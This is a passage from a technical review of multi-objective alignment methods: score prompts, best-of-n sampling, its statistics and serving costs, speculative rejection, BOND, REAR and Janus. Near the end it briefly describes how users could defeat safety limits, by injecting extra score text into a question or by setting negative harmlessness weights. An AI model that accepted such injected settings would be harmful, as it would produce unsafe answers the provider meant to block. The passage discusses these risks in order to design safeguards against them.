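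Liu, Wu and colleagues compared putting the risk setting in the prompt with feeding it directly into the model, where a small network uses it to mix several sets of parameter changes. The second approach gave more reliable control. Many of their experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, and larger models may be better at using numbers in a prompt.

The text around the weights also matters. When Lee and colleagues removed the short descriptions of the objectives from MAESTRO's prompts and left only the weights, the model covered less of the range at the extremes. MAESTRO's lead was largest on BeaverTails, which has longer prompts than the Anthropic data. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer question reduces the weights' influence on the response. If so, a test on short questions may overstate how well a method will work in a long conversation.

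Training can also teach a model to respond to requests about objectives it wasn't trained on. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives and prompted it for another pair, its outputs covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's did with the same prompts. They used reinforcement learning with weights, and it would be useful to know whether score-conditioned fine-tuning also transfers.

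### Comparisons by other teams

Several teams have used Rewards-in-Context as a baseline for their own methods. They have an interest in seeing it lose, but they test it with different data and graders. An early comparison appears in *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trains a separate model to rewrite another model's responses and is unrelated to the later *Meta-Aligner*. The researchers applied each method to Llama 2 Chat 7B and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the responses in the datasets.

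| Method | Win rate on Anthropic data (%) | Win rate on UltraFeedback (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.6 | 15.9 | none |
| Reinforcement learning on a weighted sum | 63.8 | 31.4 | 1,892 |
| Controllable Preference Optimization | 69.0 | 34.1 | 406 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 72.7 | 31.5 | 247 |
| MetaAligner, 7 billion parameters | 80.8 | 49.8 | 243 |

The win rates are averages over three objectives for the Anthropic data and four for UltraFeedback. The first row is MetaAligner's final win rates minus the improvements reported in the MetaAligner paper. The GPU hours cover all the datasets in the study.

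Rewards-in-Context did well here when scored by a judge that had no part in its training. It beat reinforcement learning by 9 points on the Anthropic data, tied with it on UltraFeedback and needed about an eighth of the GPU time. But the reinforcement learning baseline looks weak, since its win rate for helpfulness on the Anthropic data was 51.2%, below the 55% of the model it started from. MetaAligner attributes this to the equal weights, which may have let the other two objectives dominate. The comparison also gives only one result per objective for each method, so it doesn't test how well Rewards-in-Context responds to different requested scores.

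More recent comparisons do vary the weights, and Rewards-in-Context does worse in them. It failed the first test in Xu and colleagues' experiments because raising an objective's weight sometimes lowered that objective's score. On BeaverTails it also did worse than rewarded soups, reversing the original result.

The most damaging finding is that the front collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with new reward models. This finding and the good results from GPT-4 in the MetaAligner comparison could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The MetaAligner team started from a chat model that already had safety training and tested one balance of the objectives, while Lee and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 and tested the whole range. A model can give good responses at one setting and still fail to produce real differences between settings. Having GPT-4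 or human judges rate the responses on each objective separately, at every weighting, would help settle the question.

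## How best-of-n sampling works and what it costs

A score-conditioned model often produces responses that don't match the scores in its prompt. Best-of-n sampling gives it more chances: it draws n independent responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind RLHF, points out that this needs no extra training and works with almost any model. The model must pick its tokens with some randomness, or all n responses would be the same.

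Strict rejection sampling needs 1/q draws on average if a share q of the model's responses pass its test, so finding C, the full answer with warnings, takes ten draws on average in the toy example. About 12% of requests would need more than 20 draws, and a prompt with no passing response would never get an answer. Best-of-10 always stops after ten draws, but it returns C only 65% of the time. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in general. Strict rejection raises the reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-n gets better results for a given amount of drift from the original model.

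### Which response it returns

Suppose no two responses have the same score. For a response y, let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores lower. The probability that all n draws score no higher than y is Fⁿ. This includes the cases where every draw scores lower and y never appears, which have probability Gⁿ. Best-of-n therefore returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ.

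In the toy example with equal weights, B and D tie at 3.5, so the formula applies to the pair as if they were one response. With n = 4, it gives:

| Response | G | F | F⁴ − G⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0 | 0.4 | 0.026 |
| B or D: cautious partial answer, or full answer without warnings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.630 |
| C: full answer with warnings | 0.9 | 1 | 0.344 |

The average weighted sum rises from 3.4 to 3.83, mostly because refusals fall from 40% of answers to under 3%. An ideal RLHF model with the penalty strength β set to 0.57 moves about as far from the original model as best-of-4 does, but it gives C 46% of the time and still refuses 13% of the time.

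*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from a correction for repeated responses, best-of-n has the same output distribution as RLHF with a particular reward, the logarithm of the share of responses that score no higher than a given response. Because a logarithm falls steeply near zero, this reward is very low for the worst responses but differs little between good and very good ones. It also depends only on how the responses rank, so doubling every score leaves best-of-n unchanged. In RLHF that uses the scores directly as the reward, doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty for departing from the original model.

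*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that best-of-n approaches the ideal RLHF solution as responses get longer, provided n grows exponentially with their length. Other theoretical work has judged best-of-n by average true reward and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the win rate, the share of comparisons a method wins, is closer to how developers train and test reward models. They find that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal by that measure under mild conditions.

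### Distance from the original model

Researchers usually measure drift from the original model with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For best-of-n, this is the average of log(probability under best-of-n/probability under the original model) over the responses that best-of-n returns. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept its other abilities.

The usual formula follows from the distribution above if each individual response is very improbable. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below the returned one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u is then −1/n, which gives

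divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a KL divergence from the original model of 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 for n = 4, 16 and 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as an exact value. If no response has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ below the bound. At n = 16 that is 480δ, so the formula is accurate to within 0.01 if no response has a probability above about 1 in 48,000. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition.

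The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when the model has only a few likely responses. In the toy example, best-of-n can at most return C every time, and C started with a probability of 0.1. The divergence therefore can't exceed log 10, or 2.30, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Beirami and colleagues saw a similar gap with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google. For questions such as the capital of France, the formula was already too high at n of about 20.

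This error makes best-of-n look worse than it is, because published comparisons that plot reward against the formula overstate how far the method moves from the original model.

### Diminishing returns

If the scores of a model's responses follow a normal distribution, the best of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 1.77 with 16 draws, 2.34 with 64, and 3.24 with a thousand. The 12 extra draws between 4 and 16 add 0.74 standard deviations, while the next 48 add only 0.57.

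The win rate of best-of-n against a single draw also levels off as n grows. When the same reward model selects the best draw and judges the comparison, best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n.

| n | Expected best score, in standard deviations | Highest possible win rate (%) | Probability of C in the toy example | Divergence formula | Actual divergence in the toy example |
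|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94 | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98 | 0.999 | 3.17 | 2.29 |

The gains continue to a larger n when good responses are rarer. If C had a probability of 1% instead of 10%, 16 samples would include it only 15% of the time, and 64 samples only 47%. A developer who wants better responses from a small n therefore has to make good responses more common.

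### Early uses

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used best-of-n at OpenAI to compare ways of scoring summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their main models with reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n let them test a scoring method without repeating that training. They selected summaries with their reward models and with ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, and asked people to judge the results. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller n than selecting by reward model, and at a substantially lower quality.

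The following year, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-n part of its main system. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They used n = 4 for the model with 760 million parameters, n = 16 for the one with 13 billion and n = 64 for the one with 175 billion. People preferred the largest model's selected answers to answers by the people who wrote its training examples 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

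Best-of-64 won 68% of human comparisons against the same model without selection. Reinforcement learning without selection won 58% against that model, and combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for these results, including that the web is unpredictable. A system that makes 64 attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which were useful. They also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

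The 68% is good, but well below the 98% that best-of-64 could reach if people always agreed with the reward model. Much of the gain in score therefore didn't produce answers that people preferred. A better reward model should narrow the gap. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used 113 of them to select from 16 responses on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Reward models with higher benchmark scores usually selected better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

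Nakano and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation per answer between a larger model and a larger n. They found that it was usually efficient to use some selection, "but not too much". The efficient n grew with the computation budget, and they used this analysis to choose their three values of n.

### What each request costs

Best-of-n needs n generations and, for each objective, n passes through a reward model. With two objectives and n = 16, one answer takes 16 generations and 32 scoring passes.

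The n responses can share some of this work. The model processes the prompt once and stores the intermediate results in a *KV cache*, which all n responses can use. The GPU can also generate the responses in parallel as a batch. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which uses best-of-n to repair damage from hidden markers in generated text, argues that these savings keep the extra waiting time modest at n = 2, though generation takes twice the compute. Scoring can also run at the same time as the safety filters that most services already have.

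Memory limits batch size, because each response needs its own cache. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could generate at most 120 responses at once on an 80 GB Nvidia H100 with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Best-of-480 needed four such GPUs, or one GPU running four times as long.

Sun and colleagues say that waiting time hardly depends on n as long as the hardware can run everything in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, explain why waiting time on a shared server often does depend on n. When the server is full, some responses have to queue. Even when all of them fit, selection can't finish until the longest response does, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a very long one. A larger batch can also slow the generation of every token.

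Users also lose *streaming*, the display of an answer token by token as the model writes it, because the system needs complete responses to compare before it can show the winner. The system could instead select block by block, drawing several short continuations, keeping the best and continuing from there. It could then show each block as soon as it is chosen. Beirami and colleagues note that this blockwise version generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and drift with an n about ten times smaller. However, the reward model then has to score unfinished answers.

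### A serving example

Suppose a company runs a language model with 8 billion parameters and two reward models of the same size, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes 16 GB, so all three fit on an 80 GB GPU. The prompt and each response are 500 tokens long, and n is 16.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion. Assume that the GPU manages 400 trillion operations a second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes of memory a second, which is plausible for an H100. The cache takes about 0.13 MB per token in a model built like Llama 3 8B. If each model processes the prompt only once, the estimates are:

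| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 500 | 8,000 |
| Operations for generation, including the prompt (trillions) | 16 | 136 |
| Operations for scoring (trillions) | 0 | 272 |
| Language model's cache (GB) | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Seconds until the user sees the first word | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Seconds until the answer is complete | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The answer arrives less than a second later than a single response would, even though the GPU does over 25 times as many operations. Generating one response uses the GPU inefficiently because it has to read all 16 GB of the model's parameters for each token. When it generates 16 responses in a batch, each read produces 16 tokens, one per response. Scoring takes twice as many operations as generation here but only about 0.7 seconds, because a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. Smaller reward models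 would need less computation but may pick worse responses.

The delay is short only when the GPU is otherwise idle. On a busy server, the 15 discarded responses take up capacity that could have served 15 other users. The company then pays for nearly the full increase in operations, roughly one extra GPU-second per request in this example.

### Stopping weak responses early

Sun and colleagues reduce the compute needed by stopping responses that start badly. Their method, *speculative rejection*, begins with far more responses than the GPU could complete, sometimes thousands. It can start this many because short responses need little cache. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the system drops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest scores. The rest continue until memory fills up again. The system returns the complete response with the highest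 score.

Dropping low-scoring responses early works if early scores predict final ones. In one example, a user asks how to steal money from a bank account. A response that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 early on and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to explain how scored −1.88 and then −0.50. The researchers generated 1,000 responses for this example and scored them after 256 tokens. Dropping every response then scoring below the eventual best one would have saved about 85% of the tokens. That cut-off depends on final scores, which aren't available during generation, so the method drops a fixed share of responses instead.

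With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach. The team also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with those from best-of-120. The table gives the length-corrected win rates in per cent when speculative rejection drops half the responses in each round.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
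|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 120 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Best of 960 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 51.6 |
| Best of 3,840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

The last column is the most relevant to a finished assistant, because only that model had already learned to follow instructions. Drawing 32 times as many responses raised its win rate by just 4 points, and speculative rejection raised it by about 9. Sun and colleagues found that speculative rejection also improved rewards less for this model than for the others, because its shorter answers allowed fewer rounds of rejection.

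Part of the reduction in GPUs may come from better software, because the team wrote an efficient inference system for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function. The reduction was also measured against best-of-n with a very large n. A service that draws four responses per request has few to drop, and filling a whole GPU for one user makes no sense when others are waiting.

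Early scores can also miss important differences that appear later in a response. In the toy example, C and D might be worded identically until C adds its warnings at the end. A reward model that scores only the first half would give both the same score, leaving no basis for choosing which one to keep.

### Choosing n for each prompt

A fixed n wastes draws when the first response is already good. The simplest fix is to combine best-of-n with strict rejection, drawing until a response passes a test or n responses have been drawn. On the painkiller question, if the test accepts only C, this version of best-of-16 gives the same results as the ordinary one but needs 8.1 draws on average instead of 16.

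*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses such a rule for reasoning problems, returning the first answer whose estimated chance of being correct passes a threshold. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this rule gave better results with about two draws per problem than stopping by majority vote did with any number of draws. Sampling can stop after one answer if its score is high enough, while a majority vote needs several.

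A fixed threshold doesn't suit every prompt, because reward scores aren't comparable between prompts. Jacobson and colleagues therefore convert each score to u, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score lower. If the best response so far is at u, the expected gain from m more draws is

m/(m + 1) − u + uᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1)

If the best response so far is at the median (u = 0.5), four more draws raise u by 0.31 on average. If it already beats 90% of the others (u = 0.9), they raise u by only 0.02. The system should continue only if the expected gain justifies generating more responses, and it has to estimate u from the few scores it has so far.

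Several methods decide during sampling when to stop. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this decision as a search problem in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and must choose when to stop. Its method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations on two sets of prompts, one from the Anthropic data. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the reward distribution as scores come in and stops sooner when the scores are similar.

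Drawing responses one at a time saves the most generations, but the user has to wait for each one. Ten draws of 2.4 seconds would take 24 seconds, compared with a few seconds for a batch. Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches, and use the first batch's scores and duration to decide whether to draw a second. A slow first batch suggests a busy server, so the system is then less likely to draw another.

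The method was tested in simulation with four language models and three reward models. To match the reward of best-of-40, it needed 10.1% fewer generations when waiting carried no penalty. Knowing u exactly would have raised the saving to 25%, and drawing one response at a time could save at most 48.75%.

The saving changes a great deal when delay is counted as well as generations. If one second of delay counts as much as ten generations, and half of a typical batch's delay depends on its size, the method reduces the combined total by only 2.6%. If one second counts as much as 100 generations and delay is proportional to batch size, the reduction is 28.2%. The simulation assumed that the system could predict the second batch's delay perfectly from the first, so the saving on a real server would probably be smaller.

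Other methods divide a fixed number of draws among many prompts, giving more to those where the expected improvement is larger. That suits a company processing a large file overnight. Jacobson and colleagues point out that AdaBoN, a method of this type, has no advantage for a single user's request. It always uses all its draws, in two batches, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary best-of-n.

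### Training a model to imitate the selection

All these methods still repeat the search at every request, so a popular service may do better to train the model once. At one extra GPU-second per request, best-of-16 in the serving example would take about 28 million requests to match the 320 GPU-days of Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning. It would take only about 32,000 requests to match the nine GPU-hours that Lee and colleagues needed for MAESTRO. These comparisons are rough because the models and GPUs differ.

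Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train a model to give the answers that best-of-n would have selected, so that it needs only one draw per request. Simply imitating selected answers partly achieves this, but each training example takes many draws when n is large. Their method, BOND, instead repeatedly trains the model to imitate the best of two of its own responses. Taking the best of two responses from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and six rounds are equivalent to best-of-64. In the toy example, the probability of C would rise from 0.1 to 0.19 after one round and 0.344 after two.

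In the practical version, each training step uses three responses per prompt, one from the model in training and two from an *anchor*, a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. One part of the loss makes the higher-scoring anchor response more likely. The other penalises the model's own response if it scores below both anchor responses. Sessa and colleagues found that rewards rose more slowly with only the first part. The anchor follows the model as it improves, so nobody has to choose n in advance.

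On Gemma 7B, the method reached a higher reward for the same drift than standard reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. Google used the method to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models. These comparisons use reward-model scores and don't show how closely one response from the trained model matches the result of a real best-of-n search on an unfamiliar prompt. *Faster WIND*, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites alongside BOND, is an attempt to speed up the repeated rounds.

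With best-of-n, a user can change the objective weights and the system only has to rerank the responses. A model trained to imitate one ranking can't adjust this way unless its prompt includes the user's preference, as in Wang and colleagues' Directional Preference Alignment.

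## Using score prompts and best-of-n sampling together

A score prompt changes which responses a model is likely to produce, and best-of-n sampling then chooses among the ones it has produced.

Suppose the selector ranks answers to the painkiller question by their weighted sum at equal weights. It picks C, the full answer with warnings, whenever C is among the draws. Without scores in the prompt, four draws include C 34% of the time. If the prompt requests helpfulness 5, an ideal score-conditioned model gives C a third of the time and D, the full answer without warnings, otherwise. Four draws then include C 80% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 draws without the request and 8 with it.

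The average weighted sum of the returned answer shows how much each step contributes:

| Scores in the prompt | One draw | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Helpfulness 5 | 3.83 | 4.30 |
| Helpfulness 5, harmlessness 4 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

One sample with the helpfulness request does as well as the best of four without it, and adding a score to the prompt takes almost no extra compute. But the request doesn't specify a harmlessness score, so for a single sample it raises the probability of D from 20% to 67%. Keeping the request and choosing the best of four samples brings that probability back down to 20%.

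### When selection has nothing to add

In the last row of the table, an ideal model produces C every time. All the draws have the requested scores, so choosing between them by those scores is random. The same happens with a poor request. A request for helpfulness 3 produces only B, the cautious partial answer, so even a thousand draws won't include C.

Selection therefore helps only if the model sometimes misses its requested scores, as real models often do, or the prompt leaves out something that matters. In the earlier example of careless labelling, a request for 5 and 4 produced D one time in six. With four draws and an accurate reward model, D would be selected only if all four draws were D, which happens less than once in a thousand requests. A reward model that shares the labeller's errors wouldn't reject D.

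A selector can also rank responses on a quality that wasn't labelled in the language model's training data. For example, a developer who wants clearer answers could add a clarity score to the ranking immediately, whereas adding one to the prompt would mean relabelling the training data and fine-tuning the model again.

How much selection adds depends on how much the draws vary. Suppose the weighted sums follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the prompt has no scores. Suppose also that a score prompt raises the mean by 1 and halves the standard deviation. These numbers are invented, but a prompt that asks for particular scores should make the responses more alike. The expected best score is then:

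| n | No scores in the prompt | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.17 |

The score prompt's advantage nearly disappears at n = 16, and at n = 64 the prompt without scores does better. A model whose responses vary more produces more very good ones as well as more very bad ones, and best-of-n sampling discards the bad ones. Nakano and colleagues suggested a similar reason why reinforcement learning added little to best-of-64 in WebGPT. A score prompt should therefore be most useful at small n, which is what most services can afford.

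### Choosing between responses on several objectives

A selector with several objectives needs a rule for comparing responses that are good in different ways. Three simple rules are:

- return the response with the highest weighted sum
- return the response whose scores are closest to the requested ones
- return the response that scores highest on one objective among those that reach a minimum on another

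The toy responses show that the rules can give different results. Each pair of scores lists helpfulness first, and distance is the straight-line distance between two pairs.

| Responses to choose from | Weights | Requested scores | Highest weighted sum | Smallest distance | Most helpful with harmlessness of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 4 | C | B | C |
| A, B, D | 0.8, 0.2 | 5, 3.2 | D | D | B |
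| A, B | 0.3, 0.7 | 3.4, 5 | A | B | B |

The requests in the second and third rows come from the p = ∞ conversion rule. In the second row, C isn't among the draws, and only the minimum rule avoids selecting the full answer that lacks warnings. In the third, the weighted sum is slightly higher for the refusal (3.8 against 3.7), while the other two rules select the partial answer.

The first row shows how a weighted-sum selector can undo a request for a moderate score. Suppose a pharmacy wants its chatbot to give general information and leave doses to the pharmacist, so it requests helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 4. The model gives B, which meets the request, 80% of the time and C the other 20%. The weighted-sum selector picks C whenever it appears, so it returns B only 41% of the time with four samples and 3% with 16. Drawing more samples therefore makes the system follow the request less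 closely. Selecting by distance has the opposite effect and returns B 99.8% of the time with four samples.

Selecting by weighted sum is a mistake here if the user chose the score of 3 deliberately, as the pharmacy did. But a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 never asked for moderate helpfulness. The conversion rule produced the request for 3.4, and a weighted-sum selector corrects that error by returning C whenever C is among the samples. Shi and colleagues define the objective of a user with given weights as the weighted sum of rewards, so the sum is the natural selection rule when users supply weights. Distance from the requested scores makes more sense when users set those scores themselves, as in SteerLM.

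Ranking responses by their distance from the requested scores penalises a response for being better than requested. If the request is 4 for both objectives, B and C are equally far from it, though C is more helpful and just as harmless. One solution is to count only shortfalls for qualities that are always good, and to count misses in both directions for qualities such as humour or length. A developer would have to decide which rule suits each objective. In the pharmacy's case, even helpfulness needs misses counted in both directions.

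The formula that Guo and colleagues use to rank training pairs could also select among samples, since it uses distance from the requested score for objectives the prompt mentions and the plain score for the rest. It needs careful tuning, though. If the prompt requests only helpfulness 3, with equal weights and λ at 0.5, the refusal ties with B because its higher harmlessness score makes up for missing the requested helpfulness.

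Exceeding a minimum doesn't count in a response's favor, and falling just short rules it out, however good it is otherwise. Shi and colleagues use another kind of minimum to derive their decoding method. They look for the response that is most probable under the original model among those whose weighted reward reaches a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 3.5, that would be B, which passes and is more common than C or D. This keeps the output close to the original model but gives up some reward.

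### REAR

The closest experiments use prompts that state the preference in words. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates several responses to a prompt containing a question and a stated preference, then ranks them using the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. For example, if someone asks for enjoyable ways to study maths but says that they dislike games, some responses will suggest games anyway, and the ranking should place those lower.

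The score for a response y is

S(y) = log p(y | x) + λ · log [p(y | x, c) / p(y | x)]

where x is the question and c is the preference. The first term is higher for responses that are likely without the preference. The second is higher for responses that the preference makes more likely. When λ is 1, S(y) is simply the log probability of the response given both the question and the preference. The team used a λ of 20 for most tests, which gives much more influence to the preference.

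By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the second term equals p(c | x, y)/p(c | x), so it measures how strongly the response indicates the preference. In principle, a score-conditioned model could use the same ratio to rank its own samples. If the prompt requests helpfulness 5 on the painkiller question, the ratio is 3.3 for both C and D. D gets the higher total because it is more probable without the request. This selector therefore wouldn't protect an objective that the request leaves out, whereas a harmlessness reward model would.

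Zhang and colleagues derive the formula by splitting a hidden reward into a part for the question and a part for the preference. The proof defines the second part as whatever remains after subtracting the first, so such a split always exists, but its usefulness has to be judged from the experiments.

One test of REAR used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and compared REAR with 16 draws to a single greedy response, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. On the part of the PrefEval benchmark where users state their preferences explicitly, REAR raised the score from 67.0 to 74.1, while asking the same model to judge its own 16 responses gave only 69.0. On Multifaceted Bench, which gives each question its own preferences and grading criteria, REAR raised the score from 75.3 to 76.3. It also did better than an 8-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks,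 with the same number of draws.

Selection can overemphasise a preference, just as a prompt can. Raising λ made the responses follow the preference more closely but also made them less helpful, so the PrefEval score peaked at λ = 20 and fell to 71.4 at λ = 50.

One test shows how the gain from selection changes as the prompt loses influence. The team inserted unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, which made the model much more likely to ignore the preference.

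| Turns inserted | Greedy response | Best of 16 with REAR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 29.9 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 18.3 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The gain is largest with five inserted turns, where the model follows the preference only occasionally. With 100 turns, there may be few good draws to select. The toy example predicts roughly this pattern, but the selector also missed many good draws. If the scores were simple success rates, every question were equally hard, and each draw succeeded as often as the greedy response, 16 draws would include a success 90% of the time with five inserted turns, but REAR scored 29.9. Some questions may have had no good draws, and on others the selector probably picked a bad one.

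Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of the preference on 500 maths problems, again with 16 draws. The model answered 82.6% correctly when told to be rigorous and double-check the result, and 81.8% when simply told to solve the problem step by step. When told to be a creative fiction writer, it answered 74.8% correctly, almost the same as one greedy response with no added instruction (74.6%).

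These results show that the content of the instruction matters. But the instruction appears both in the prompt that generates the draws and in the formula that ranks them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from better draws and how much from better selection. It also has no condition that samples only one response per instruction.

### Janus

*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) puts preferences into the system message, the text that sets a model's behaviour before the user's question. The team, which is not the one behind MAESTRO, used GPT-4 Turbo to write 197,000 system messages, three for each of about 66,000 instructions, and a response to suit each one. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on this data to produce Janus.

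A system message might describe a coding tutor who offers several solutions to students with basic knowledge. The team also trained a reward model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, where one response suited the given system message and the other suited a different one. The reward model learns to score a response against the preference in the system message, so it can serve many preferences.

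GPT-4 Turbo rated answers to 921 test prompts, which had new system messages, on a scale from 1 to 5. A version of Janus trained on a third of the data averaged 4.14 with one response per prompt and 4.28 with the best of 64. After further training with direct preference optimisation, it averaged 4.24 and 4.31. Choosing the best of 64 added half as much after this training, 0.07 points instead of 0.14, perhaps because the responses had fewer faults to avoid. Both gains are small for 64 responses. On the questions from AlpacaEval, one of the five sources of test prompts, choosing the best of 64 made no difference to the score of the model before the further training.

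Janus did only slightly worse when Lee and colleagues removed the system messages at test time, so much of its score may reflect general quality instead of attention to each person's preferences. They didn't repeat the best-of-64 test without the messages, which would have shown how much selection alone can improve the responses.

None of these experiments isolates the joint effect of numerical scores and best-of-n sampling. REAR and Janus express preferences in words, and neither tests several values of n with and without the preference in the prompt. Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM with greedy decoding, and Yang and colleagues used their filter only on training data.

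To test the two methods together, researchers could prompt the model with several combinations of scores, as well as no scores, and select the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples for each prompt. The judges would have to be independent of the reward models used for labelling and selection. If score prompts make responses more alike, their advantage over the prompt without scores should shrink as n grows, and might eventually reverse.

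### Limits on what users can request

If users can ask for more humour in the prompt, they may also be able to ask for less safety. Yang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues are both concerned about malicious users, and a test with Perspective API showed that SteerLM's toxicity setting works. Preferences written in words carry the same risk. Lee and colleagues included a harmlessness element in every system message when they trained Janus, and they suggest adding a moderation model such as Llama Guard.

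Dong and colleagues propose letting users control only some of the attributes unless they show an acceptable use for the others, such as testing a model for weaknesses. The researchers still prefer to give developers explicit control over a model's values instead of imposing values that developers can't change.

To apply this restriction, the provider has to write the safety scores into the prompt, because a prompt that requests only helpfulness 5 makes D the most likely painkiller answer. The provider also has to limit how weights are converted to scores, because a zero weight on harmlessness can be converted into a request for a harmful answer that the user never wanted. If the system never requested less than 4 for harmlessness, a user who put all the weight on helpfulness would get C instead of D.

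A selector needs similar limits on its weights. Shi and colleagues' decoding method accepts negative weights, which reward a response for doing badly on an objective. A selector with a negative weight on harmlessness would favor the most harmful draw.

Users may also try to get around the limits. Rewards-in-Context writes its scores as ordinary text after the question, so someone could type a second set of scores into the question. Removing the score markers from users' messages would make this harder. None of these limits works once people can run the model themselves, because they can then write the whole prompt. For example, NVIDIA put a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

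### A fixed safety minimum

Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters. One option is a minimum harmlessness score in the selector that users can't change. The user's weights then rank only the responses that pass. With a minimum of 4, the toy example gives:

| Scores in the prompt | Draws that pass | Chance that none of four passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.2% |
| Helpfulness 5 | 33% | 20% |
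| Helpfulness 5, harmlessness 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Helpfulness 5, harmlessness 2 | 0% | 100% |

The minimum blocks the harmful request in the last row, but drawing more responses won't produce one that passes. The system therefore needs a fallback, and the simplest is a prepared refusal.

In the second row, one in five users who only wanted a helpful answer would get a refusal, which is a poor result. Instead of refusing, the system could try again with safety scores chosen by the provider, or use such scores for some of the original draws. If two of the four prompts requested helpfulness 5 and the other two requested harmlessness 4, an ideal model would always produce at least one response that passes. The chance of finding C would fall only from 80% to 75%.

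The minimum is only as reliable as the reward model used to check it. A fixed threshold on the reward model's scores has the same weakness here as it does when used to decide when to stop sampling, so a classifier trained to estimate the probability of harm may work better. Drawing more responses also gives harmful ones more chances to pass by mistake. If every response is harmful, the check wrongly passes 5% of them, and its errors are independent, then at least one of 16 responses will pass 56% of the time.

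### Controllable Safety Alignment

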